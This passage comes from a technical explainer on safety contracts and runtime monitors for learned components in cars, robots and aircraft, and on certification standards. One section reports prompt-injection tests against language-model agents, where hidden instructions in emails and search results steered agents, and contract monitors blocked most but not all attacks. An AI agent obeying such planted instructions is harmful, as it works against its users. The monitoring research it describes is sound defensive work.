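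LaneNet dates from 2018, and YOLOv8n, which finds the vehicle ahead, dates from 2023. A newer detector might fail in fewer of the 45 scenarios and make different errors in the rest, so these recovery rates may not apply to it. The Bayesian network also receives only the detectors' estimates, not the image. It therefore infers the same possible states from an estimate of 40 metres in fog as in sunshine, and cannot allow for larger errors when visibility drops.

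### Switching to a simpler controller

The correction still relies on the learned component, so the system needs another way to stay safe if a monitor shows that the component is no longer reliable. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) divides into an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that determines when to switch between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a ground-collision avoidance system for aircraft whose safe controller performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

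The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. If a car needs 25 metres to stop, an alarm 24 metres from an obstacle comes too late for braking to prevent a collision. In some designs, the system computes a safe trajectory at every step and keeps the latest one in reserve, so engineers do not have to verify the backup controller in advance.

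A fallback is harder to design for perception, because even a simple braking controller has to know where the obstacle is. Ferreira and colleagues note that engineers often resort to handing control to a human or braking hard. Handing over control is hazardous when there is little time to react, and braking hard may be unsafe on a motorway.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a laser scanner (lidar) and a geometric algorithm with no learned parts. The algorithm looks for abrupt changes in slope between neighbouring laser points and does not classify the obstacle. In simplified form, the paper's analysis shows that the algorithm detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. From this, the designer can calculate how far away the car will detect an obstacle of a given height, and so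 the highest speed at which it can stop in time.

This guarantee has assumptions of its own:

- The laser beams return from the ground and from obstacles, which may fail in rain, smoke or fog, or on very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- At least one beam hits the ground in front of the obstacle.
- The obstacle is stationary or moving away.
- The sensors and brakes work, and data arrives on time.

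Fog can break the camera's assumption and the fallback's at the same time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze reduces the lidar's range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100. A range of 75 metres in clear air would shrink to 7.5 metres in haze. Even a car that reacted instantly and braked at 8 m/s² could then stop in time only if it was travelling below about 11 m/s. In dense fog, the range would be 0.75 metres. The nearest ground point that the roof-mounted scanner in their example normally detects is 6.7 metres away, so it would no longer detect any obstacle. The car must therefore slow down or stop before the fog becomes that dense.

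The fallback also brakes for obstacles in neighbouring lanes. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the fallback use the learned system's lane estimates to reduce needless stops. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest. The paper proves that this preserves the original guarantee against missed obstacles if the lane detector is correct and independent of the obstacle detector.

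Bansal and colleagues call the two detectors independent as long as neither uses the other's output. In their main experiment, both outputs come from a single driving network that processes the same camera and lidar data, so one disturbance could affect both. If the network misses an obstacle and also draws the lane in the wrong place, the fallback may ignore the obstacle too. They acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover simultaneous failures and that the earlier design is less risky in this case.

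### False alarms and late alarms

A monitor that stops the car too often makes the car useless. One common measure in the survey by Ferreira and colleagues is the share of bad inputs a monitor catches when it accepts 95% of good ones. At ten images a second, a monitor that rejects 5% of good images raises a false alarm every two seconds on average.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured this trade-off on recordings of real driving. Their monitor predicts whether a driving network's planned path will lead to a collision. With one false alarm every two minutes, it detected between 33.6% and 54.0% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the driving network. With one every 30 seconds, it detected between 70.9% and 83.9%. The test used only 50 minutes of recordings, far too little to measure a more acceptable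 rate such as one false alarm an hour. The researchers also counted an episode as detected if the alarm came after it had begun, so these figures may overstate how often a car would have had time to react.

Monitors based on simple rules can be worse. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested one based on a 2-second time gap to other traffic. The monitor flagged 4 of 9 unsafe trajectories and 33 of 91 safe ones, so about nine out of ten alarms were false.

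Whether an alarm comes early enough depends on the situation. Xiong and colleagues also had a simulated car brake to a standstill as soon as their monitor raised an alarm, which reduced the collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. The rate fell from 36.6% to 0.6% with stationary obstacles, but only from 85.2% to 55.6% with oncoming vehicles, which can still hit a stopped car. Every scenario in the simulator was dangerous, so the experiment does not show how often the car would brake needlessly in ordinary traffic.

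*Dual Stress* (2026) reports that braking from the moment of an alarm prevented 82 of 85 simulated collisions. Braking at other moments might also have prevented many of them, but the researchers had not yet run that comparison.

Waiting for confirmation delays a monitor's alarms, just as it delays braking, so the designer has to subtract the delay from the error budget. If the braking car's monitor needs five more suspicious estimates after the first, the car travels another 10 metres at 20 m/s while the monitor waits, but it had only 7 metres to spare with perfect perception.

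### What to repeat after retraining

Many developers store images from operation, label them and use them to retrain the network. Ferreira and colleagues expect long-term safety benefits from including the images that a monitor has flagged. But the retrained network is a new component, and test results for the old one do not carry over. What the team has to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | Repeat | Still valid |
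|---|---|---|
| Retrained network, same contract | Tests of the perception contract; error tables and bounds; inferred sets of states; monitors tuned to the old network | Proofs about the controller, the brakes and the combination of contracts |
| Retrained network, weaker guarantee | All of the above, and the proof that the system tolerates the larger error | The contract for the brakes |
| New camera or image processing | Tests of the perception contract with new images; monitors of image quality | Proofs that use only the perception contract |
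| New controller | Proofs about the controller; failure rates measured in complete runs | Image-by-image tests, for the states they cover |
| Wider operating conditions | Every contract whose assumption excludes the new conditions | Contracts that already cover them |

The proof for a fallback remains valid only if the fallback does not use the retrained network. If it relies on the network's lane estimates, the team has to test those estimates again as well.

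The team can repeat some of the tests without driving again, by running stored images through the new network and comparing the estimates with the recorded true states. But it has to collect new complete runs before it can recompute the probabilities in a stochastic contract, because the new network makes the car steer and brake differently and so takes it into different states. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study in which simulation revealed safety violations that tests on stored data had missed.

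The results should be broken down by condition, because an overall improvement can hide a decline in one condition. Suppose retraining halves a car's overall share of failed runs from 2% to 1%, but the share at night, when a tenth of the runs take place, triples from 2% to 6%.

The team should set some of the flagged images aside for testing, because images used for retraining can no longer serve as independent tests. If the team tests 20 retrained versions at 99.9% confidence and releases one that passes, the chance that at least one inadequate version passes can rise from 0.1% to almost 2%. The team can avoid this by testing the chosen version again on a fresh set of runs.

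The Simplex architecture can make switching to a retrained network safer. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, its original purpose was to test new controllers and update control software on systems where a failure would be dangerous. A verified fallback can likewise protect the car while the team tests the retrained network, as long as the fallback's own assumptions hold.

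For each version, the team should record:

- the exact program, network weights, image processing and camera settings in the car;
- the training data, and the test data that the team kept separate;
- the contract, including what any probability refers to;
- the number of runs and violations in each condition;
- the proofs that the team reused, and the contracts on which they depend;
- the monitors' thresholds, delays and false-alarm rates, and the assumptions of the fallback.

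The first item should describe the software that runs in the car, not only the trained network. If a supplier compresses the network after training, the team has to test the perception contract again.

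## Contracts for language and vision-language models

The contracts described so far cover outputs that a tester can compare with a measurement. If a component estimates a distance as 27 metres and the true distance is 25, the error is 2 metres. Language models are neural networks trained to generate text, and vision-language models also take images as input. They produce scene descriptions, plans and interpretations of instructions, which often have no single true value.

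Suppose a car's vision-language model describes a street with the words "a woman with a pushchair is about to cross". To check conformance, testers would need the set M(x) of permitted outputs for the true state x, but nobody can list all the correct descriptions of a street. An error bound would need a scale for how wrong a description is, and there is no obvious way to score one that leaves out the pushchair. It may not yet be true or false that the woman is about to cross, because she may not have decided.

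Plans and instructions pose a similar problem. Many different plans can be good, and "maintain a safe distance" has no exact meaning until somebody specifies the speed, road surface and traffic.

### A structured description with a contract on it

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda published in October 2026, proposes a safety argument that does not require verifying the whole model. The model must convert its input into an explicit structured description, such as a list of objects with their types, positions and relations, and it never controls the machine directly. The designer defines the contract on this description, and formal tools verify the planners, monitors and controllers that use it.

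For the woman with the pushchair, the description might list one pedestrian, 24 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right of the car's path. Testers can compare both numbers with measurements, so the methods of the earlier sections apply. The description must also replace "about to cross" with a claim that testers can check, such as "will enter the car's path within 2 seconds".

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, the contract has to specify much more than the output format. The table applies the paper's list of what to specify to pedestrian detection in a city car, using illustrative numbers.

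| Item | Entry in the contract |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle, other object, unknown; a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian |
| Units and coordinates | Metres ahead of the front bumper, and metres to the left or right of the car's centre line |
| Time span | The moment the camera took the image; the record expires 0.3 seconds later |
| Uncertainty | A probability for each object type, and a rectangle on the road that contains the object |
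| Source of evidence | Camera, image number and model version |
| Unknown | Objects that the model cannot classify have the type "unknown"; areas that it cannot see have the status "not visible" |
| Assumption | Daylight, no fog, clean lens, speed of at most 10 m/s |
| Guarantee | Every 0.1 seconds, a new record marks each area up to 40 metres ahead as clear, occupied or not visible; throughout at least 99.9% of encounters with a pedestrian, no area containing the person is marked clear |

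The controller needs the time the image was taken because the record is always slightly out of date. In 0.3 seconds, a car at 10 m/s travels 3 metres and a pedestrian walking at 2 m/s moves 0.6 metres. With the image's timestamp, the controller can calculate the record's age and allow for both movements.

The guarantee covers areas of road rather than listing objects, because a list of objects looks the same whether the road is empty or the model has missed someone. An engineer can then prove that the car always stops before any area not marked clear, without knowing anything about the model. As in the third section, the contract must also limit false alarms, which here are needless "not visible" reports.

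Schuler's *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components* proposes a similar contract with four parts: a typed record, a versioned set of rules, a monitor and a log of decisions. Schuler separates assumptions that a monitor can check directly, such as the age of a record, from those that need statistical evidence. The second group includes the stated probabilities and whether the model uses the word "pedestrian" as the contract defines it. A new model may fill in the same fields but make different errors.

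### Well-formed records can be false

Software can force a model to produce a record in the right format by blocking, at each step, any text that would break the format. *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) uses this technique for robot planning. A vision-language model first lists the objects in an image. It then describes the relations between them, using only names from that list and objects of the right type. This stops it from calling the same block "red", "red block" and "red square" in different places. The model can still report that the red block is on top of the wrong block, because a false relation has the same format as a true one.

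The system also treats each relation as either true or false, with probabilities left to future work. This could be dangerous in traffic. Suppose ten people stand at the kerb, and each has a 30% probability of stepping into the road. If the interface rounds each prediction to "stays on the kerb", the planner receives a description of a safe street. But if the ten people decide independently, the probability that at least one steps out is 97%.

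*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a structured description helps a robot complete its tasks. In one approach, the model answered yes-or-no questions about an image, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and a conventional planner used the answers to choose actions. In the other, the model chose the actions itself. The table shows averages over five openly available models and four variants of each approach, with 75 tasks of each kind.

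| Tasks completed | Model describes, planner decides | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking coloured blocks | 46% | 9% |
| Simulated household tasks | 5% | 34% |

All the blocks were visible, and the models described them accurately. In the household, the robot saw only part of the scene at a time, and errors in the descriptions added up. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, it gets every answer right in a 40-question task only about 13% of the time. These results measure task completion rather than safety, because a planner that gives up after a wrong answer fails the task but may do no harm.

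Azirar and colleagues later reported state-of-the-art results on the same benchmark using structured descriptions. But their system received the household scenes as text, so the results do not show that newer models can reliably describe a cluttered room from images.

### Agents that act through tool calls

Language-model agents already have a structured interface because they act by calling tools, such as a function that issues refunds. Each call has a name and exact arguments, so a monitor can check it without interpreting an image or a sentence.

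Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, put assume-guarantee contracts on these calls. In one example, the agent needs approval before issuing a refund, which may not exceed $42. If the agent tries to refund $50, the monitor blocks the call and reports the violated contract to the model. The contracts also include assumptions about the agent's surroundings, for example that another service supplies valid authorisation data.

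The researchers tested the contracts on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The written procedure allowed some tasks and forbade others.

| Safeguard | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

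With a weaker model, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98%. The monitor's verdict on a call does not depend on which model proposed it.

Catching an unsafe run depends on whether somebody has written a contract for the rule it breaks. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe runs recorded with 23 models, and their contracts caught only about 75%. They attribute the rest to gaps in what the contracts covered.

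A monitor of tool calls also misses harm that involves no call. In another test, attackers hid instructions in emails and search results that the agent would read. The contracts reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that the contracts missed, the agent made no malicious call, for instance because the attacker only wanted to influence its written reply. Xiao and Liu work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for the monitor, so an independent replication would be useful.

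Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, proved that an agent handling returns for an online shop obeys eight of its nine checkable rules, whatever calls the language model proposes. The proof uses the abstraction in which M(x) contains every conceivable output. That abstraction is useless for the lane-keeping car in the first section, but it works here because a guard program, 91 lines of Python, can refuse a call. The guard broke the ninth rule because two of the shop's instructions contradicted each other. Without the guard, a solver immediately found that the agent could issue a $406 refund in its first turn.

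A shop can usually refuse a refund without danger, but a moving car needs a fallback, which has the difficulties described in the previous section.

### Models that turn images straight into actions

Vision-language-action models convert camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a structural limitation of these models: they do not represent the consequences of their actions and cannot abstain. They also produce no scene description for which a designer could write a contract. Asking the model to produce a description would not solve the problem, because the description could include a pedestrian who has no effect on the movements.

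A designer can still put a contract on the movements. They are specified as numbers with units, so a simple program can enforce limits on speed, force and reach. But whether a movement will hit somebody depends on where that person is, so checking for this still requires perception. *Pre-VLA* (2026) uses a second neural network to screen each short sequence of movements before the robot carries it out. That network is also learned, so it needs its own contract.

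Adding a structured description can also discard useful information. A cyclist who glances over her shoulder may be about to turn, but if the vocabulary has no entry for a glance, that information will not reach the planner. Schuler acknowledges that designers of some end-to-end systems may couple the parts tightly on purpose.

### Contracts drafted by language models

Most requirements exist only as prose, and turning them into contracts takes a lot of expert work. The October 2026 agenda suggests having language models draft the contracts and independent tools check them. It gives the example of TARGET, which uses a language model to translate traffic rules into a small formal language. Conventional software then checks the translations and turns them into simulated driving tests.

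*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) shows how checking can improve an assumption drafted by a language model. In one example, a function reads four bytes from a memory address p. The language model first proposes the assumption that p is not null, which is too weak because fewer than four bytes may be readable at that address. After a solver finds a counterexample, the language model strengthens the assumption to require four readable bytes.

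A solver can find this mistake because it has the program, but it cannot check whether a contract expresses what its author wanted. *VerusEval* (2026) describes this gap for Rust programs, where the verifier checks the program against the generated contract but nothing checks the contract against the intended behaviour. Machine-drafted proofs have the same gap, since a proof checker accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement.

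Shashank tested how well Claude models translate written requirements for four hardware designs into formal properties. All 98 translations were well formed, but only 44 (45%) matched the intended meaning. For a hardware buffer, one model turned the rule that "the producer shall not push while full" into an assumption. Two guarantees then required nothing of the buffer, as with the contracts in the third section whose assumptions never hold.

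In Shashank's Formal Context Protocol (FCP), two models translate each requirement separately. A solver then looks for a behaviour that one translation allows and the other forbids, and a person decides which translation is right. The table compares FCP with trusting the models' own checks, which were formal properties for the hardware and test suites for ten programming tasks.

| | Hardware | Programs |
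|---|---|---|
| Cases in which a design or program violated a requirement | 244 | 33 |
| Wrongly approved by the models' own checks | 56 | 33 |
| Wrongly approved by FCP | 0 | 3 |

One programming task was to calculate the total price in an online shop. Shipping was free for baskets worth $50 or more, and adding items could not lower the total. These rules conflicted, because a $49.99 basket cost $54.98 with shipping, while a $50.00 basket cost $50.00. Three models detected the contradiction, and each resolved it differently. Each program passed all of its model's own tests, which numbered between 134 and 745, but broke one of the rules.

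In the hardware study, all 45 disagreements between two translations revealed real errors, but 2 of the 11 translations on which both models agreed were also wrong. FCP's three wrong approvals also came from agreement. A gift card had a limit of $500 and a $5 bonus for large deposits, and the instructions did not make clear whether the bonus counted towards the limit. Both translations and all three programs assumed that it did, but it was not meant to. Adding a third translation deliberately based on the other reading removed these errors, but Shashank designed this step after seeing the failure.

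The method leaves a lot of work for people because it accepted only 31 of 104 translations without review on correct hardware designs. It also did not always find more problems than a model simply told to ask questions before programming. In a test with short programming requests that were ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete, FCP raised a question backed by a solver result for 34 of 53, while the same kind of model with only that instruction asked a question for about 56 of 60.

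These figures come from a single researcher's study that used only Claude models. Shashank also planted contradictions and ambiguities in the requirements, so the error rates may not apply to ordinary requirements. The study does show that a drafted contract can pass every formal check and still be wrong.

Other researchers have checked the meaning of a draft in different ways. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) evaluates generated contracts against a reference program that the model has not seen, and uses variants written by ChatGPT to test whether the contracts are strong enough. This works for a benchmark, but an engineer with a new requirement has no reference program. *Better Specifications, Better Code* (2026) has a language model audit each contract and repair it up to five times, which may not help if the auditor misreads the requirement in the same way. In *Function Contracts and Beyond*,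 Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) rely on people to connect the contracts for C libraries to the intended requirements, which they estimate took between 10 minutes and 8 hours per case.

Drafted contracts for perception are harder to check than any of these because only tests can show whether the component conforms, as explained in the fourth section.

### Is the structured interface worth having?

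The main argument for the agenda is that full verification of a general-purpose model is a remote prospect. Nobody can write a complete specification for such a model, so even a verifier with no limits would have nothing to check the model against. A structured description gives testers something to measure and helps engineers tell whether a crash began with a wrong description or a wrong decision. It also limits the work of replacing the model, as long as tests show that the new one satisfies the same contract.

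The main argument against this approach is that nobody has demonstrated all of it. The agenda describes systems that implement parts of it, but no vehicle or robot whose safety depends on the complete chain. Schuler's proposal is a plan for a doctoral thesis, and its software has not yet been written. The agenda also acknowledges that if the model omits a pedestrian, every later step can be formally correct and still wrong about the street. The interface makes it possible to measure such omissions but does not reduce how often they occur.

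The evidence so far supports the approach for tool calls, where a monitor can read exact values. The household results show that the evidence is much weaker for cameras, and the approach does not yet offer much for models that go straight from images to movements. For a safety-critical function such as braking for pedestrians, a dedicated detector currently gives a designer a better basis for a contract, because testers can measure its errors directly. A vision-language model can add information, for example that a child may follow a ball rolling into the road, as long as its output can only make the car more cautious.

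The agenda recommends starting with tasks where a tool can check the answer, such as drafting specifications or translating code. Complete systems come next, and researchers would have to show that the safety argument still holds when the model or surroundings change. The agenda leaves direct verification of foundation models until much later, beginning with small models used only to guard other models.

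## Agreeing contracts with suppliers and certifiers

A car maker often buys its obstacle detector from a supplier. The car maker knows how much error the car can tolerate, because it has the safety requirement, the controller and the brakes. The supplier knows how large the detector's errors are and which conditions make them worse. The two companies usually don't see each other's models, so neither can write the whole contract alone.

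### Who writes which half

The manufacturer can derive the guarantee it needs, as in the third section. The supplier can state what it guarantees and under which assumptions. The supplier's contract meets the manufacturer's needs if it refines the manufacturer's contract.

The car from the third section brakes when its estimated distance is 35 metres or less, and it receives a new estimate every 0.1 seconds. The manufacturer wants it to drive at up to 20 m/s on dry roads, where it decelerates at 8 m/s², and at up to 16 m/s in light rain, where it decelerates at only 5 m/s². Under the error-budget formula, the estimate can be too high by at most 7 metres on dry roads and 6.8 metres in light rain. The manufacturer sends the supplier these two limits and the conditions in which they apply.

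The supplier's tests support a limit of 4 metres on dry roads and 8 metres in rain. This offer refines the requirement for dry roads but not for rain. The manufacturer then lowers the top speed in rain to 15 m/s, which raises the permitted overestimate to 10 metres, and accepts the offer. They reach this agreement without the supplier learning how well the car brakes or the manufacturer seeing the weights or the training images.

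The contract has to state the delay in computing each estimate as well as the limits, because the car keeps moving during the computation. If each estimate is 0.1 seconds old when it arrives, the car has travelled another 2 metres at 20 m/s, or 1.5 metres at 15 m/s. The total overestimate is then 6 metres on dry roads and 9.5 metres in rain, which is still acceptable. The delay has to be agreed in writing because only the supplier can say how long the computation takes, and only the manufacturer knows how far the car moves in that time.

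### What each company must disclose

| | Must disclose | Can keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Exact meaning of each output; assumptions; delay; test results for each condition and how it chose the tests; every change to the component | Weights, network design, training images |
| Manufacturer | Camera position and windscreen; speeds, places and weather in which the car will drive; how the car treats a missing estimate | Controller code, brake model, safety proof |

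The manufacturer can check the supplier's test results by running the compiled program on its own images, with measured distances, that the supplier has never seen. A conformance test needs only inputs and outputs. Tools that verify neural networks need the weights, but an independent assessor could run these tools under a confidentiality agreement and report only the results.

Components from different suppliers can share a weakness that is not apparent from their contracts. If two suppliers started from the same publicly available network, their cameras may miss the same obstacles. A manufacturer that relies on the cameras failing independently therefore has to ask where the networks and the training data came from, even though neither contract covers this.

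A guarantee in this sense becomes a legal promise only if the purchase agreement includes it, and what the manufacturer can then claim depends on the agreement and its governing law. Compensation after a crash doesn't make the estimates more accurate, so a supplier's guarantee without evidence is still an assumption in the safety argument.

### A contract sheet for a distance estimator

The sheet below records the agreement from the example. All figures are illustrative.

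| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Front distance estimator, version 4.2; identifiers of the compiled program, weights and image processing; camera type, lens and mounting position |
| Output | Every 0.1 seconds, the distance in metres from the front bumper to the nearest obstacle in the lane, or "clear", or "unavailable"; the time at which the camera took the image |
| Assumptions | Daylight; visibility of at least 200 metres; at most 2 millimetres of rain per hour; clean lens; at most 20 m/s on dry roads and 15 m/s in rain; the obstacle is a stationary vehicle at least 1.5 metres wide |
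| Guarantee for obstacles | In at least 99.9% of approaches, every estimate between 60 and 20 metres from the obstacle is at most 4 metres too high (8 metres in rain) and at most 0.1 seconds old; "clear" and "unavailable" count as violations |
| Guarantee for clear roads | When the lane is clear for at least 45 metres, an estimate of 35 metres or less occurs at most once per 1,000 hours on average |
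| Evidence | 6,905 independent approaches on dry roads and 6,905 in rain, all on a test track, without a violation; 6,908 hours of driving without a false alarm; no overlap with the training data; 99.9% confidence in each figure |
| Action if an assumption fails | The supplier's monitor reports "unavailable" within 0.5 seconds; the manufacturer's controller slows the car and brings it to a safe stop |
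| Action if a guarantee fails | The car switches to its fallback when camera and radar disagree by more than their contracts allow; the manufacturer stores the images and informs the supplier within 24 hours |
| Changes | Any change to the weights, image processing, camera or chip requires a new version number and new evidence |

The formula in the sixth section gives 6,905 as the smallest number of clean runs that supports a bound of 99.9% at 99.9% confidence. That bound would be far too weak for a whole fleet if the camera were each car's only protection, so the agreement has to include the fallback.

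Another possible action is to go back to an earlier version. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Contract-based Software Design for Dependable Systems* (Okumus, Ramic and Kugele, 2025) describes a method, for functions such as lane keeping, that returns to the last validated model when the current one violates its safety contract. This helps if retraining introduced the fault, but not if the old model has the same weakness.

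### Road-vehicle standards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera misses an obstacle in glare. Developers have to specify the intended function and its known limitations, search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, and set validation targets. They can use test statistics to show they have met the targets. The triggering conditions are useful for writing a contract's assumption, because the designer has to either exclude each condition that the component cannot handle or protect the car from it in some other way.

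ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. (A PAS is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard.) Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 derive safety requirements for the learned part from those for the vehicle, manage the data as part of the safety work, and present an argument linking the evidence to the requirements. The guarantee in a perception contract can serve as one of the requirements for the learned part. Neither document requires a formal proof about a neural network.

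### Aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, describes the evidence it expects in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). Applicants have to show that a system performs its intended function within its declared operational domain. The evidence includes defined requirements, robustness tests, monitoring in operation, and controls on how the developer collected and labelled the data.

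EASA acknowledges that a learned system's behaviour may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from the system to its parts, as engineers do for conventional software. It asks whether the model performs its function "at an appropriate level of performance", which leaves room for statistical evidence. But it also considers a model's behaviour inseparable from its data and learning process, so the authority may still ask about the training data even if a contract lets the manufacturer work without it. EASA suggests that authorities ask what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. A supplier could therefore show its data to the authority or an assessor instead of its customer.

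Most of the European rules were still unfinished in autumn 2026. EASA's guidance of March 2024 covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them under human oversight. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a third issue of the guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and operations where the human may be absent. A separate proposal of November 2025 would introduce detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains.

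The industry standard is also a draft. The American body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing it under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee's presentation of the seventh draft, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), defines a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models together with the data processing they need. Developers have to assure the constituent as one unit. For the distance estimator, that would include the code that crops and rescales images.

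Requirements come from the system level, as in a contract. The draft's approach to machine-learning safety is performance-based, using performance thresholds and acceptable error. A guarantee with a stated probability fits this approach well if the remaining errors are acceptable under the system's safety assessment.

The first version would cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It would also apply only up to development assurance level C, on a scale where level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. It would therefore exclude a camera-based landing system whose failure could destroy the aircraft, but it could include the "No Entry" sign warning that Pai analysed, because losing that warning is only a minor failure.

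The first ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, the committee planned to publish it in June 2026, but the web page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, now lists a target date of 31 December 2026.

| Document | Specification of the learned component | Statistical evidence | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Specification of the whole function and its limitations | Accepted for validation targets | No proof required |
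| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for the AI system | Accepted as part of the safety argument | No proof required |
| EASA guidance | Requirements and a declared operational domain | Accepted, with evidence that the data is representative | Possible way to meet some objectives |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | Requirements derived from the system level | Central, because the approach is performance-based | Absent from the committee's 2025 presentation |

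The draft technical specification ISO/IEC 42119-3 includes formal methods among the ways to check AI systems in any industry. Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training and operate within a defined domain. Both conditions make a contract easier to maintain.

### The EASA and Collins Aerospace study

The entry for formal methods in EASA's row is based largely on a study that EASA and the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace published together in April 2023. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the test case, a deep-learning model that estimates how much longer mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so an error doesn't directly affect the control of an aircraft.

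Cofer (2023) reports in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the team checked three kinds of property: stability, robustness and monotonicity. Stability is much the same as the local robustness described in the second section, while robustness here concerns inputs near the edge of the operating conditions. Monotonicity means that the output moves in only one direction as an input changes. For example, the estimated life should not increase as signs of wear get worse. The team checked the quality of the data with statistical methods.

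The study found that formal methods can help to meet some of EASA's key objectives for stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs. It deliberately did not recommend a particular tool.

This is good evidence that a regulator will consider such proofs. However, the bearing estimator is much easier to specify than a camera-based component, because an engineer can state in advance how the estimate should respond to wear.

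Cofer, who works at Collins, makes a similar distinction and proposes starting with two groups of applications. In the first, a failure has only minor effects, and developers could treat the model largely as a black box and test it against its requirements. In the second, the network has a few numerical inputs with known ranges. He thinks such networks could be approved even for the most critical functions if developers justify the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data. Complex vision networks could not yet meet these objectives. The draft standard is more restrictive about critical functions and allows only up to level C, even for small networks.

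One of Cofer's examples shows why a proof can be worth the effort for a small network. Engineers used a verification tool on a Boeing network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. The tool found that the aircraft always turned away from another flying dangerously close in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

### The cost of two truck modules

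Few published figures show how much effort contracts take. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) gives one for conventional software in Scania trucks. One of its two modules warns the driver when the steering fluid is low, and the other blocks a gearbox when shifting could make an electric vehicle's motor run too fast.

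For each module, the researchers wrote two kinds of contract. A functional contract states what the code must compute. An interface contract lists the functions in other modules that the code may call, and in what order. A verification engineer took about two weeks to specify and verify each module, including roughly a day for the interface contract.

People did almost all of this work. The steering-fluid module has 88 lines of C and 271 lines of contracts. Once the contracts were written, the verifier proved all 80 conditions for this module in 8.4 seconds of processor time, and all 86 for the gearbox module in 14.8 seconds. The researchers struggled with the poor quality of the written requirements for the steering-fluid module, and with coding conventions that Scania's engineers took for granted. They could consult the existing code and reuse some earlier contracts, so a team starting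 from nothing would probably need longer.

Their method treats the contract as trusted and the code as untrusted, whether it comes from a subcontractor, a junior engineer or a language model. A manufacturer can sensibly treat a supplier's neural network the same way, but has to rely mainly on tests instead of a proof.

The two weeks are therefore a point of comparison, not an estimate for learned components, where the effort depends mostly on data. If each approach on the contract sheet takes five minutes of track time, the 6,905 approaches for each weather condition take about 575 hours, or more than 14 working weeks. The team would have to repeat much of this testing after retraining.

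### Why industry has been slow to adopt contracts

Okumus and colleagues reviewed 288 papers on contract-based design and concluded that industry has not widely adopted it, despite its strong theory. They linked 42 papers to aerospace and 27 to cars, but could not link 165 to any particular industry. Only two papers proposed contracts for learned components. The team collected the papers in July 2023 and searched for established terms such as "design by contract", so they may have missed newer work on perception contracts.

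The tools are one obstacle. Collins Aerospace (2026) names two barriers to formal methods in general: they do not scale well enough to real systems, and their user interfaces are designed for experts. Even with ScenicProver, which automates much of the work, somebody has to write precise contracts.

Unclear written requirements are another obstacle, as both the Scania study and the interviews by Habibullah and colleagues showed. Writing a contract forces a company to clarify them early. This saves trouble later, but the department that does the extra work may not be the one that benefits.

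Commercial incentives probably matter too, because the supplier and the manufacturer can both prefer a vague agreement, even though it gives the safety engineer nothing to use in a proof. A supplier that promises a typical error of 1 metre commits to very little. If it guarantees an error of at most 4 metres in 99.9% of approaches, the customer can test the claim and may demand compensation if it fails. The manufacturer may also hesitate to commit to requirements while it is still changing the controller.

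Finally, companies don't know how much credit a certifier will give them. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research that ended in 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify learned components with confidence. A company that invests in contracts before the rules are final may later have to produce different evidence. But much of the work would still be useful, because every document in the table above calls for requirements and for evidence that the system meets them.

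### Questions for a reviewer

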